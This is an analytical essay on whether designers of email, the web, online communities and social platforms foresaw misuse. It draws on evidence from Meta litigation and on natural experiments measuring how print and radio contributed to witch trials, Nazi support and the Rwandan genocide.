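In 1982 Postel wrote the internet's standard mail protocol, SMTP, which again did not require proof of who had sent a message. He already knew about junk messages, since he had described the problem seven years earlier and the DEC advertisement had since provided a real example.

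The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd* puts spam at "up to 90%" of all email. The page is undated and the figure is a maximum, so it gives a rough idea of how large the problem became but not when. A few spammers could account for a share that large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people use email and all but one of them send ten messages a day, about a million in total. If the remaining person sends nine million, 90% of the mail is spam, although 99.999% of users behave as the designers expected. In the formula for expected harm, the number of attempts per misuser has grown enormously while the share of misusers has stayed tiny. Thuerk's team had to type in addresses by hand, and it would have been hard to guess from their work how little effort sending a message would later take.

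### Berners-Lee's proposal

The World Wide Web began as a way to keep knowledge from being lost at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, when people left, typically after two years. In *Information Management*, Tim Berners-Lee (1989) proposed a system of linked documents. He described its users as several thousand people, many of them very creative, "all working toward common goals".

In his proposal for the web, Berners-Lee wrote under the heading "Non requirements" that copyright enforcement and data security were of secondary importance at CERN, where exchanging information still mattered more than secrecy. Few designers have assumed a benign user so openly, and the assumption was accurate for CERN. He thought existing file protection would be enough for sensitive data. He knew that sophisticated authorization and accounting systems were possible, but explicitly did not propose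 one. He also wanted people to be able to link systems together without "any central control or coordination".

Berners-Lee foresaw that the need to keep track of information would spread beyond the laboratory he was designing for, which weakens the defense that he could not have known the public would come. He called CERN "a model in miniature of the rest of world in a few years time", meaning that others would soon face the same problem of losing information, and he expected commercial products to solve it within ten years. But he did not discuss how users elsewhere might differ from physicists.

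He also wrote that, with enough links between people, projects and documents, a computer could analyse them automatically and show the real structure of an organization, including which groups were tightly knit. He presented this as a help to management and did not mention that a police force or an advertiser might want the same analysis for other reasons.

### What they said later

Clark republished his paper in 2013 with comments. He found it "somewhat odd" that the word "security" had not come up, and wrote that it was difficult to reconstruct the designers' state of mind. He was more definite about misbehaving hosts, writing that the designers had anticipated the problem in 1988 but had "no view as to how to think about it". He had put security first in the requirements he drew up for a new internet around 2008.

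The comment about hosts is fairly credible because it agrees with what he wrote in 1988. His surprise at the missing word is weaker evidence, because by 2013 everyone in his field had spent two decades worrying about security. People can also mix famous stories into their own memories. In *Free Speech and ARPAnet*, the engineer Craig Partridge recalled that a vendor was reprimanded for a mass mailing in 1984. When someone asked whether he meant the DEC message, which was before his time, he conceded that hearing about it might have affected his memory of a milder incident.

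In 2014, on the web's twenty-fifth anniversary, Berners-Lee called for a bill of rights for its users, partly in response to mass surveillance and to companies that exploit personal data. Techdirt's *On The Web's 25th Anniversary, Berners-Lee Calls For A Bill of Rights* quotes him as saying, "These issues have crept up on us." He was speaking for users in general and did not say what he had expected in 1989, though the remark suggests surprise.

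### LambdaMOO

A small online community, LambdaMOO, had meanwhile shown what could happen when strangers met under invented names. It was a virtual mansion made of text, where each user controlled a character and could build new objects. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, opened it in October 1990, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*.

Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993) describes the best-known case of abuse on LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. One night in March 1993, a user called Mr. Bungle entered its crowded living room and used a "voodoo doll", a program that attributed actions to other people's characters. For some time he made everyone there read descriptions of two characters suffering and committing sexual violence. One of the victims wrote afterwards that voodoo dolls were mostly amusing and that she mostly trusted people to behave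 with "some veneer of civility". Users could block someone's text from their own screens, but everyone else in the room could still read it.

By then Curtis and the other administrators, known as wizards, already knew that users could behave badly, having spent years settling their quarrels. Four months before the attack, the wizards had announced that they would deal only with technical matters and leave social ones to the community. The community had no rules against what Mr. Bungle had done and no procedure for making any. After three days of argument, one wizard deleted Mr. Bungle's account on his own initiative.

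Curtis then built a system of petitions and binding votes. Within eight months, users had held a dozen ballots and gained a form of arbitration and a command for ejecting disruptive guests. Curtis acted quickly once he learned of a serious harm, as one would expect if he had underestimated it. But the wizards' earlier withdrawal suggests that they knew about lesser abuse and had tired of it. The ban also failed, because the same person apparently returned within days with a new name and internet account. Anyone who planned an online community after December 1993 could have read all this in a newspaper, so it is hard to call harassment on later social platforms unforeseeable.

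### Whether a truer picture would have changed the design

Defenders of the early designers reply that openness made the internet and the web grow, and that nobody could have known who would join. Openness probably did help. Clark's designers made few demands on the networks they connected, and Berners-Lee let anyone add a link without asking permission. But that doesn't mean every safeguard would have slowed growth. According to Stanford University, Curtis worried that a measure to make LambdaMOO's users more accountable would stifle its growth, and growth did not slow. This example is weak evidence about how stricter checks would have affected the internet, because it involves one mild measure on one free service.

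The claim that the builders could not have foreseen later users is only partly true. Metcalfe noticed in 1973 that the audience was wider than anyone had intended, and by 1988 Clark was writing about "non-military consumers". But the builders could not have known how many people would use the network, or how little it would cost one person to reach all the others.

The stronger objection is that a better picture of users might not have been enough. Metcalfe, Thomas and Postel each had at least part of one, yet mail systems still didn't verify senders. Verification would not have stopped spam by itself either. In *the point of domain authentication* (2021), a message to a mailing list on mail standards, an engineer argued that authentication is useful for recognizing known good senders, so that filters can treat all other mail more harshly. That requires somebody to keep track of reputations.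 On the ARPANET, a complaint to Thuerk's boss served the same purpose, but Mr. Bungle could simply open another account. The most helpful forecast would have been that people would one day have no boss to call about a user's behavior.

Building encryption into email early would have been much easier than adding it later. In a 2026 discussion of mail standards, *draft-ietf-emailcore-as-28 ietf last call Secdir review*, a participant reported that 16% of the hosts that exchange mail with Yahoo still do not encrypt the connection, so software that insisted on encryption could not work with the existing system. Another message in the discussion, *A different look*, argues that real confidentiality is incompatible with the 1982 protocol and would need a new one.

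## What social platforms' own records show

Few social media companies circulated their design debates the way the internet's builders did. Most of what outsiders know about what these companies expected comes from leaked memos, testimony to lawmakers, reports the companies commissioned, and exhibits in lawsuits. These records sometimes show whether a company failed to foresee a harm or foresaw it and carried on.

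A dated internal document can prove that someone at the company knew about a harm by that date. It proves less about the company as a whole, because the people who set its priorities may never have read it.

How a document became public also matters. People who leak memos usually choose shocking ones, and plaintiffs choose exhibits that help their case. Sometimes the law determines what plaintiffs look for. New Mexico sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, partly under a public nuisance statute. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explain that the statute covers only those who act "knowingly". The state's lawyers therefore had good reason to find documents in which employees described a harm, and no reason to show the court a planning meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Executives who testify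 have the opposite interest, since it is less damaging to have been naive than to have known. Counting the public cases will therefore not show how common ignorance and acceptance are.

The cases fall roughly into three groups: harms a company had not imagined, harms it had imagined but judged rare, and harms it knew about and tolerated.

### Harms the companies had not imagined

Twitter users can sort accounts into lists, and harassers used lists to track their targets. In February 2017 Twitter's designers stopped notifying people when someone added them to a list, hoping to spare victims of harassment. Critics immediately pointed out that harassers could now compile and share lists of targets without the targets knowing. Twitter reversed the change within hours, according to New Design Congress' *On Weaponised Design*, an essay on how ordinary features help attackers.

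The essay blames such failures on designing for an "ideal user". It quotes the web developer Eric Meyer, who used the phrase in 2014 after Facebook showed him a cheerful review of his year featuring his daughter, who had died that year. Meyer's case was a mistake and involved no misuse. Twitter's designers made their change to thwart harassers, so they did have misusers in mind. But they seem to have thought of the notification as the harm without asking what a harasser would do once it was gone.

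Facebook's account of Russian interference in the 2016 US election is similar. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, a written statement for two Senate committees dated 10 April, Zuckerberg (2018) called Facebook "an idealistic and optimistic company" that had for most of its existence focused on the good that connecting people can bring. He wrote that the company "didn't take a broad enough view of our responsibility" and called this his mistake. He came close to admitting the idealized-user assumption, but he was answering angry senators after a string of scandals, and the details only partly support the admission.

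By his account, Facebook's security team had known about Russian hackers for years. Before the election it detected several threats, including activity by a group that the US government has linked to Russian military intelligence. But the team was mainly watching for hacking and malware, and it learned only after the election that others had used networks of fake accounts to promote or attack candidates. About 470 accounts and pages linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, had published around 80,000 posts in two years, and Facebook estimated that 126 million people may have received some of the agency's content. Facebook had more than two billion users, roughly four million for each of those accounts and pages.

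In both cases the company had anticipated hostile users but not how they would use ordinary features such as lists, pages and advertisements. So the claim that designers pictured only benign users is false here, even though the harm surprised them. Zuckerberg also described a feature for finding people by phone number or email address, which helped when several people had the same name. Some people had abused it to match phone numbers they already had to public profiles. He wrote that Facebook shut the feature down when it learned of the abuse, about two weeks before he testified.

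Companies' claims to be surprised by misuse are not always convincing. At the New Mexico trial, Meta spent considerable time showing that teenagers often got around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet the judge wrote that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its AI chatbots as intended. An expert on child exploitation had testified that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualized interactions. The judge found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that some users would use them maliciously or mischievously. His finding is about what the chatbots' designers should have foreseen, since he did not need to determine what they had believed.

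### Harms they had imagined but judged rare

In 2007 Facebook began letting other companies' apps see a user's friends and some information about them. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, made a personality quiz in 2013 that around 300,000 people installed. Through them he got some information about tens of millions of their friends, at least seventy or so for each person who took the quiz.

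By then Facebook had anticipated dishonest developers, at least in general terms, because its policies forbade developers to share people's data without consent. In 2014 it announced restrictions "to prevent abusive apps", which stopped most access to data about users' friends. The next year *The Guardian* revealed that Kogan had passed the data his app had collected to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook banned the app and demanded formal certification that everyone had deleted the data. In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica might not have deleted it, though the firm said it had.

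A certificate of this kind, like the sealed software disk that Woolgar described, mainly restrains honest people. Facebook would probably have checked if it had thought dishonest developers were common. It may also have preferred not to check closely because apps made its service more useful. The testimony doesn't show which explanation is right.

The best-known internal document is "The Ugly", a memo of 18 June 2016 that BuzzFeed published in March 2018 and The Next Web (2018) reprinted. Its writer, Andrew Bosworth, then oversaw Facebook's advertising and business platform, according to the Press Herald. He told employees that connecting people might help someone find love or save a person on the brink of suicide. But he also wrote, "Maybe it costs a life by exposing someone to bullies," and said someone might die in a terrorist attack "coordinated on our tools". He concluded that the company's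 growth work was justified anyway, including what he called "questionable contact importing practices", as Engadget's *Leaked Facebook memo* (2018) quotes him.

After the leak, Bosworth said that he had not agreed with the memo even when he wrote it and had wanted to provoke debate, and Zuckerberg said that most people at Facebook, himself included, had disagreed with it strongly (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). These replies are relevant to whether Facebook accepted such deaths for the sake of growth, but not to whether its executives could imagine them. Whatever Bosworth believed, he had written to his colleagues about deaths involving a bully and a terrorist. The word "maybe" suggests that he thought of these cases as exceptions, though a reader who takes the memo's conclusion at face value could reasonably think he tolerated them.

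The memo is weaker evidence of foresight than its wording suggests. Bosworth had been at Facebook for ten years when he wrote it, so it doesn't show what the designers expected at the start. Gizmodo notes that he posted it one day after Antonio Perkins, 28, captured his own murder on Facebook Live, so it may have been partly a reaction to that death.

Perkins did not misuse Facebook Live, a product often cited as one whose makers should have expected violence. He was an ordinary user who became a victim of violence while filming, so even a designer who had carefully imagined a killer seeking an audience would have missed his case. His death also doesn't show what Live's designers expected when they launched it, so the case does not clearly belong in any of the three groups.

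### Harms they knew about and tolerated

In 2018 Facebook commissioned BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights, to study its effects in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control and spoke to about sixty people and organizations there. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, dated October 2018, reports that Facebook had around 20 million users in Myanmar but no staff in the country, and that a minority of users were spreading hatred and inciting violence.

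Civil society organizations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. One person outside the company told BSR that it had taken real action only after four years of appeals, when a letter from such organizations attracted attention. Warofka (2018), replying for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, agreed with BSR's conclusion that before 2018 the company had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to incite offline violence.

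The UN was also investigating at the time, and in March 2018 the chairman of its fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In August the mission recommended investigating six senior military figures for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The mission described Facebook as a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). BSR was more cautious, writing that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Natural experiments can measure that relationship better than a company's records can.

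Facebook's own figures suggest that it could have acted sooner against hate speech in Myanmar. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on there, and learned of the rest from others. By the third quarter of 2018, after it had set up a dedicated team and hired dozens of reviewers who spoke the local languages, the share was 63%. These percentages exclude hate speech that nobody reported or found.

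"Tolerated" may still be too strong a word for Myanmar. BSR observed that the platform and its rules relied on assumptions, such as freedom of speech and the rule of law, that did not hold there. Facebook had received the warnings, but it may have taken working courts and police for granted and so failed to grasp how serious the warnings were.

Instagram suggests accounts that it predicts a user will engage with, and it applied the same method to adults who were looking for children. In June 2019, Meta tested this internally and found that people who followed minors' accounts received suggestions for similar accounts. A document from that month reports that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In a chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that a feature called People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

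The chat message is an informal remark, and the 26% can't show how strongly the system favoured groomers unless we know how often it recommended teenagers to other adults. But Meta's staff had a name for the harmful user and had measured what the product did for him, so the claim that designers pictured only benign users is false in this case, at least from 2019. Arturo Bejar, a former senior engineer, explained to the jury that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest is little girls.

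Sixteen months after the test, employees were still discussing the problem. New Mexico sued in December 2023, and the judge noted that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the litigation. He still ordered Meta never to recommend a minor's account to an adult with no connection to the minor. The quoted documents do not show who decided what to do about the 2019 results, or why.

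Much of the trial was about compulsive use, which is a different problem because it involves no misuser. A 2018 Meta report described autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications as "addictive-like". According to an August 2022 presentation, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health, but the judge thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence. He also found that Meta's platforms have real value for many people and that other companies share the blame. Snapchat, for instance, is the main platform criminals use for sextortion, in which they threaten to expose someone's intimate images.

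### The case that incentives explain the misses

Critics often argue that platform designers understood misuse well enough, but that money kept them from preventing it. Platforms sell advertisers their users' attention, so they build features that hold attention and connect people, and these features also help misusers. A system that is good at helping birdwatchers find each other is also good at helping a predator find children. Safeguards usually make such features somewhat less effective for everybody.

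A Meta presentation from May 2020 showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. The company sees that loss quickly. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms who testified for the state, found that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments. Such experiments do not detect harm to victims that takes years to surface, and most of that harm falls on people outside the company.

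A safeguard costs a company even more when its competitors don't adopt it. The New Mexico judge declined to ban infinite scrolling and autoplay, partly because removing them from only one company's products could unreasonably harm its ability to compete. He also thought strict age checks on Meta alone would move users to other platforms. Meta's executives presumably took this concern seriously too, since it persuaded even a judge who had found the company liable.

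Penalties might correct the incentive, but they have been late and fairly small. In March 2026 the New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August the judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention. Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) compares the $942 million total with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The total equals less than six days of that profit. A safeguard that reduced profit by 2% for one year would cost $1.2 billion, so a company that cared only about money and expected no other lawsuits would choose to pay the $942 million.

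If this argument is right, a clearer idea of who would misuse the platforms would have made little difference, and companies will have responded quickly to harms that were cheap to fix and slowly to those that were expensive. The cases with usable dates allow a rough test of that pattern.

| Harm | When the company learned of it | When it acted | Likely cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden lists of targets on Twitter | February 2017 | Within hours | Almost none |
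| Matching phone numbers to Facebook profiles | March 2018, by its own account | At once, by its own account | Loss of a minor convenience |
| Incitement in Myanmar | Warnings from 2012 | Mainly in 2018 | A dedicated team and about 100 reviewers |
| Instagram recommending teenagers to groomers | June 2019 at the latest | Significant improvements after December 2023, perhaps some earlier | Fewer connections and less engagement |

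The pattern mostly fits, but there are only four cases, and the cheap fixes were also technically simple. Myanmar fits badly, because Facebook already had about 15,000 people working on security and content review worldwide in April 2018, and a hundred more reviewers would have added less than 1%. The country had about 1% of Facebook's users. The incentive argument could still explain the delay if Myanmar earned the company too little to attract attention, but distance and ignorance would explain it just as well.

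Russian interference on Facebook is also difficult to explain by the company's greed. The Internet Research Agency spent approximately $100,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, a negligible sum for a company of Facebook's size. At most, the wish to grow may have made Facebook reluctant to restrict new accounts and advertisers.

The companies reject the argument. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that protecting Facebook's community was more important than maximizing profits. He said the company would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year, and that this spending would significantly reduce its profitability. After the New Mexico ruling, Meta said it worked hard to keep people safe, had been open about how difficult it is to identify and remove bad actors, and would appeal. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that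 found it to blame* (2026) reports that the company has also appealed a Los Angeles jury's March 2026 verdict in a case about addictive design.

Zuckerberg's figures show that Facebook was willing to spend a lot on safety once the scandals had broken, but not that it would have done so earlier, when only outsiders and some of its own staff were complaining. Critics who disagree about the law still tend to fault the company's priorities. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns against celebrating the verdicts but also accuses Meta of "prioritizing growth metrics over user safety". New Design Congress reports that current and former Twitter employees described a general lack of interest in dealing with abuse, which the company's leaders publicly denied.

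Incentives can also affect what people imagine. An employee whose success depends on how much time users spend on the platform has little reason to ask whether a feature might also appeal to people who would misuse it, and after a few years may honestly not think of it. Lawsuits could make this worse. Meta's 2019 test became evidence against the company, so other firms may conclude that it is safer not to measure misuse.

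In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The payment is more than a quarter of Meta's 2025 profit, and many safeguards look cheap by comparison. If incentives were the main obstacle, Meta should now also address known misuse that the settlement does not cover. The deal ended a federal trial in California before Zuckerberg could testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), so the jury there never heard what he had known.

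## Natural experiments on the harm done through print, radio and social media

The consultants who studied Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar could show that people had used it to spread hatred, but not how much of the violence would have happened without it. To estimate that, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an accident gave some people more exposure to a technology than otherwise similar people had. They then compare the harm in the two groups.

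Radio has provided the clearest natural experiments. In an invented example, a group of villages are all equally far from a transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to half of them. An average of 24 people per village attack a neighbour where the signal arrives, and 20 where it is blocked. If the villages are otherwise alike, radio led four of those 24 people to attack, or one in six. The estimate is wrong if the hill affects violence in some other way, such as by keeping the police away. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups looked alike before the broadcasts began, and whether a harmless station with similar coverage also appears to cause violence.

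These studies measure harm but contain no evidence about what the designers of the press, the radio or Facebook foresaw. Even a large effect does not show whether the designers expected it. The studies still help in judging forecasts of misuse, because such forecasts depend on harmful demand, the number of people who want to do a given harm and would use a given technology for it. The studies give some idea of how much that number varies and why.

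### Witch trials after the *Malleus maleficarum*

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. People had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on this scale. In the *Malleus maleficarum*, first printed in 1487, the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer argued that witches belonged to a conspiracy with the devil. He urged secular judges to try them and to allow torture and hearsay that courts normally forbade.

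Sociologists have compared the dates of the book's editions with the dates of first witch trials in 553 Central European cities, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions. For each year from 1400 to 1650, the researchers counted the editions of the previous ten years, which averaged 1.09. When the count was 2.82, one standard deviation above the average, a city's odds of holding its first trial were 29.7% higher. Roughly one city in a thousand held its first trial in any given year, so an increase of this size brings the rate to about 1.3 in a thousand.

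This is an observational study rather than a natural experiment, because nothing as arbitrary as the position of a hill determined which cities got the book. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 29.7% comes from comparing periods rather than cities. Other changes between those periods could explain part of it, although the study controls for religious battles, harvest weather and the type of city government.

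A difference between places would have been more convincing, but distance from the printing city showed no relationship with trials. The researchers call the association with printing modest. They reasonably point out that books travel, and that they knew where each edition was printed but not how many copies it had or who bought them. They therefore could not distinguish a city whose judges owned the book from one whose judges had never seen it.

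Printers may have been responding to demand, since those who expected witch trials would also have expected to sell a manual for them. The researchers reply that only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. But this rules out only local demand, because if books travelled so widely that distance didn't matter, printers could also have been serving customers elsewhere.

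Individual cases are some evidence that the book influenced judges. Nuremberg's city council consulted it in 1489 while considering charges against residents, and in the early 1580s the authorities in Trier explicitly used it to justify and conduct trials. Cities also seem to have been influenced by trials nearby, since those close to recent trials were more likely to begin their own.

Calling the *Malleus* a misuse of printing is a later judgment. Kramer's book appeared with a papal bull against witchcraft, an imperial decree and the approval of Cologne's theological faculty. Eight years earlier, the pope had authorized the University of Cologne to police printing, so some of the people best placed to stop the book had endorsed it. In 1532 Emperor Charles V made harmful magic a capital crime.

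The churchmen who promoted printing hoped it would spread sound religion, and many educated people thought Kramer's book did that, so by their standards it was a proper use of the press. Someone in 1487 who correctly predicted the witch trials might have listed them among the benefits of printing. Historians who count unpredicted misuses therefore include some that nobody at the time would have considered harmful, however carefully they had thought about bad users.

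### The same transmitters under different control

The way control of German radio changed makes its effects unusually easy to see. Until 1929, the stations broadcast almost no politics. From then until January 1933, Weimar governments used them for their own speeches and kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. He spoke on the radio sixteen times in the five weeks before the March election.

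Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters. They compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception had no significant effect on the party's vote. The party gained less in districts with good reception in 1930, but more in those districts in March 1933.

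| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Exposure in Germany was less accidental than in the example of the hill, because much of the country is flat and broadcasters placed transmitters near big cities to reach as many people as possible. The researchers had to adjust for population, distance to cities, occupations, earlier votes and many other factors, and they could not be certain that they had accounted for everything.

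The reversal is more persuasive than the adjustments. A hidden difference between districts could explain both results only if it held the Nazis back in 1930 and helped them in 1933. This is possible, since the Nazis were arresting opponents and attacking their meetings before the March election, and may have done so more in some places than in others. But it is much less plausible than a hidden difference that always worked in the same direction. The estimates of how Germany would have voted without radio are less reliable, because even the district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had more than four per hundred households.

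The Nazi radio campaign was apparently less persuasive than the Weimar one. If each subscription represented four eligible voters, radio dissuaded 36.8% of its audience from voting for extremist parties in 1930 and persuaded 9.8% to vote for the Nazis in 1933. Adena and colleagues suggest this was because the Nazis had less time and were aiming at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Talking people out of voting for a party is also easier than talking them into it, because they can stay at home.

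The transmitters and the audience hardly changed between November 1932 and March 1933, but radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed. Someone with perfect knowledge of German listeners could not have predicted this without knowing who would control the stations. The people in control used the stations as they intended, so "misuse" describes this case no better than it describes the *Malleus*.

Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech help mass media to protect a democracy. Their account also suggests that measures to keep hostile speakers off a channel can make it more valuable to whoever captures it. Germany enforced its restrictions in the second half of 1932 by centralizing the regional broadcasters and putting them under the interior ministry, so Hitler inherited a system that a single ministry could direct.

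*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) studies Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who became powerful on American radio without government backing. His program had 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s, although the head of the Radio Corporation of America had expected radio to disarm demagogues. Coughlin began with sermons and turned to economics and politics during the Depression. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but attacked him fiercely by 1936 and was openly antisemitic by 1938.

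Wang calculated how strong Coughlin's signal would have been in each county if the earth were smooth, and compared counties where this figure was the same but hills had weakened the real signal by different amounts. In 1936, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points, and the effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. Stations that did not carry the program had no such effect. Coughlin had probably not chosen his stations to hurt Roosevelt, because 25 of the 33 had already carried him in 1933, when he still supported the president.

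Wang's other results are closer to measures of harm than votes against a president, which are not harmful in themselves. Cities where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger in the late 1930s were about nine percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization. Counties with a similarly stronger signal bought 17% less in war bonds per person in 1944. There are no county records of who listened, and signal strength is only a rough substitute for them.

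Station owners eventually stopped Coughlin. CBS had dropped him in 1931, but he bought time from individual stations and built his own network. In late 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters barred controversial subjects from sponsored programs. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and he was off the air in 1940. Some of the damage to Roosevelt lasted, as places that had received a stronger signal still gave him fewer votes in 1940 and 1944.

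### How much radio added to the genocide in Rwanda

From April to July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, together with militias and many ordinary citizens, killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The year before, members of the extremist movement had founded a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them and made clear that nobody would punish the killers. Straus notes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that the genocide became a textbook case of hate speech leading to mass violence, and that an international tribunal convicted two radio journalists and a print journalist of inciting it.

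Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, mapped the reception of RTLM's two transmitters in 1,065 Rwandan villages. He compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from hills that happened to block the signal, which created a natural experiment. He measured participation in the genocide from the records of local courts, which had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly as militia members, and about 432,000 for individual violence.

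Participation in the genocide was 12–13% higher in villages where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation greater. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants nationwide, or 10%, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect. He also found some signs that RTLM was most effective where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a relatively small minority.

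Much of RTLM's effect was on people who could not receive the station. It added an estimated 6,000 militia participants in villages with reception and another 16,000 through the influence of neighbouring villages. These 22,000 people make up about 29% of those prosecuted for militia violence, whereas RTLM accounts for about 7% of those prosecuted for individual violence. This pattern would make sense if the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders who then recruited others face to face. Because militias probably did most of the killing, RTLM may account for a larger share of the deaths than of the participants.

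Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that receiving a signal is different from listening to it. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, only about 20% of the population had reception, yet 34% of households owned a radio. Danning cites research from Zambia and Kenya, where people carried radios to the fields or gathered to listen. Danning also reports that a Rwandan militia member would sit on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. Listening may therefore have varied less from village to village than reception did.

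The objection weakens the measurements but does not clearly weaken the conclusion. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the two groups differed less in exposure than they appear to on the map, and comparing them would normally understate radio's effect. The comparison would overstate the effect only if the map's errors were systematically related to violence. Danning suggests this could have happened if the same terrain affected both the predicted signal and where people chose to live, but does not show that it did.

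Danning also removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that it predicted participation in other villages just as well. This is a reasonable argument against treating reception as a major influence. But if radio accounted for only a tenth of the participation, and villages differed in many other ways, leaving it out might barely change the predictions even if the effect was real.

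Danning also cites the criminologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes. But comparing whole communes discards the chance local differences in terrain on which Yanagizawa-Drott's method depends. It also brings back the problem that reception was better in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived.

Interviews with perpetrators challenge the popular story more seriously. According to Danning, Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilized most of them, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. In a summary reprinted in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide*, Straus rejects the conventional view of RTLM's importance. He thought the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in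 the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that an estimate of radio's average effect cannot disprove this.

Both could easily be right, since an effect of 10% leaves nine participants in ten whom the station did not bring in. Yanagizawa-Drott's finding about neighbouring villages also fits the interviews, because it implies that most of the extra militia members joined because of people they met. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, announced his critique in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. That title goes further than his article, in which he concedes that most interview studies found at least some effect of radio.

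### Where the hostility already existed

The German study also covered the period after the Nazis had consolidated their power. Adena and colleagues measured ordinary people's hostility to Jews by the number of antisemitic letters that people in each city sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. They also used the number of Jews the authorities deported before 1942, which depended largely on denunciations by neighbours. On average, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger went with 22% more letters and 21% more deportations.

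Radio had opposite effects in different cities. Adena and colleagues separated cities by whether their inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In cities with such a pogrom, the effect of radio was roughly three times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The researchers think that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to distrust the regime.

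Using an event from six centuries earlier to measure attitudes surely misclassifies some cities. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924 instead, but this measure gave no clear sign of a backlash. The evidence for a backlash therefore comes from a single measure and a fairly small group of cities, so that result is less certain than the finding that propaganda worked best on people who already agreed with it.

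If the backlash is real, the broadcasts must have changed at least some listeners' minds, in one direction or the other. Propaganda can also work without changing anyone's opinion of its targets, by convincing people who are already hostile that nobody will punish them, but that alone would not have made people in other cities less willing to denounce their neighbours.

On the internet, many people can send messages as well as receive them, so control of the channel is less concentrated than it was in radio. Existing hostility still seems to matter. Danning cites a 2015 study in which Chan and colleagues found that the arrival of broadband increased racial hate crime in the United States only in areas with higher levels of racism.

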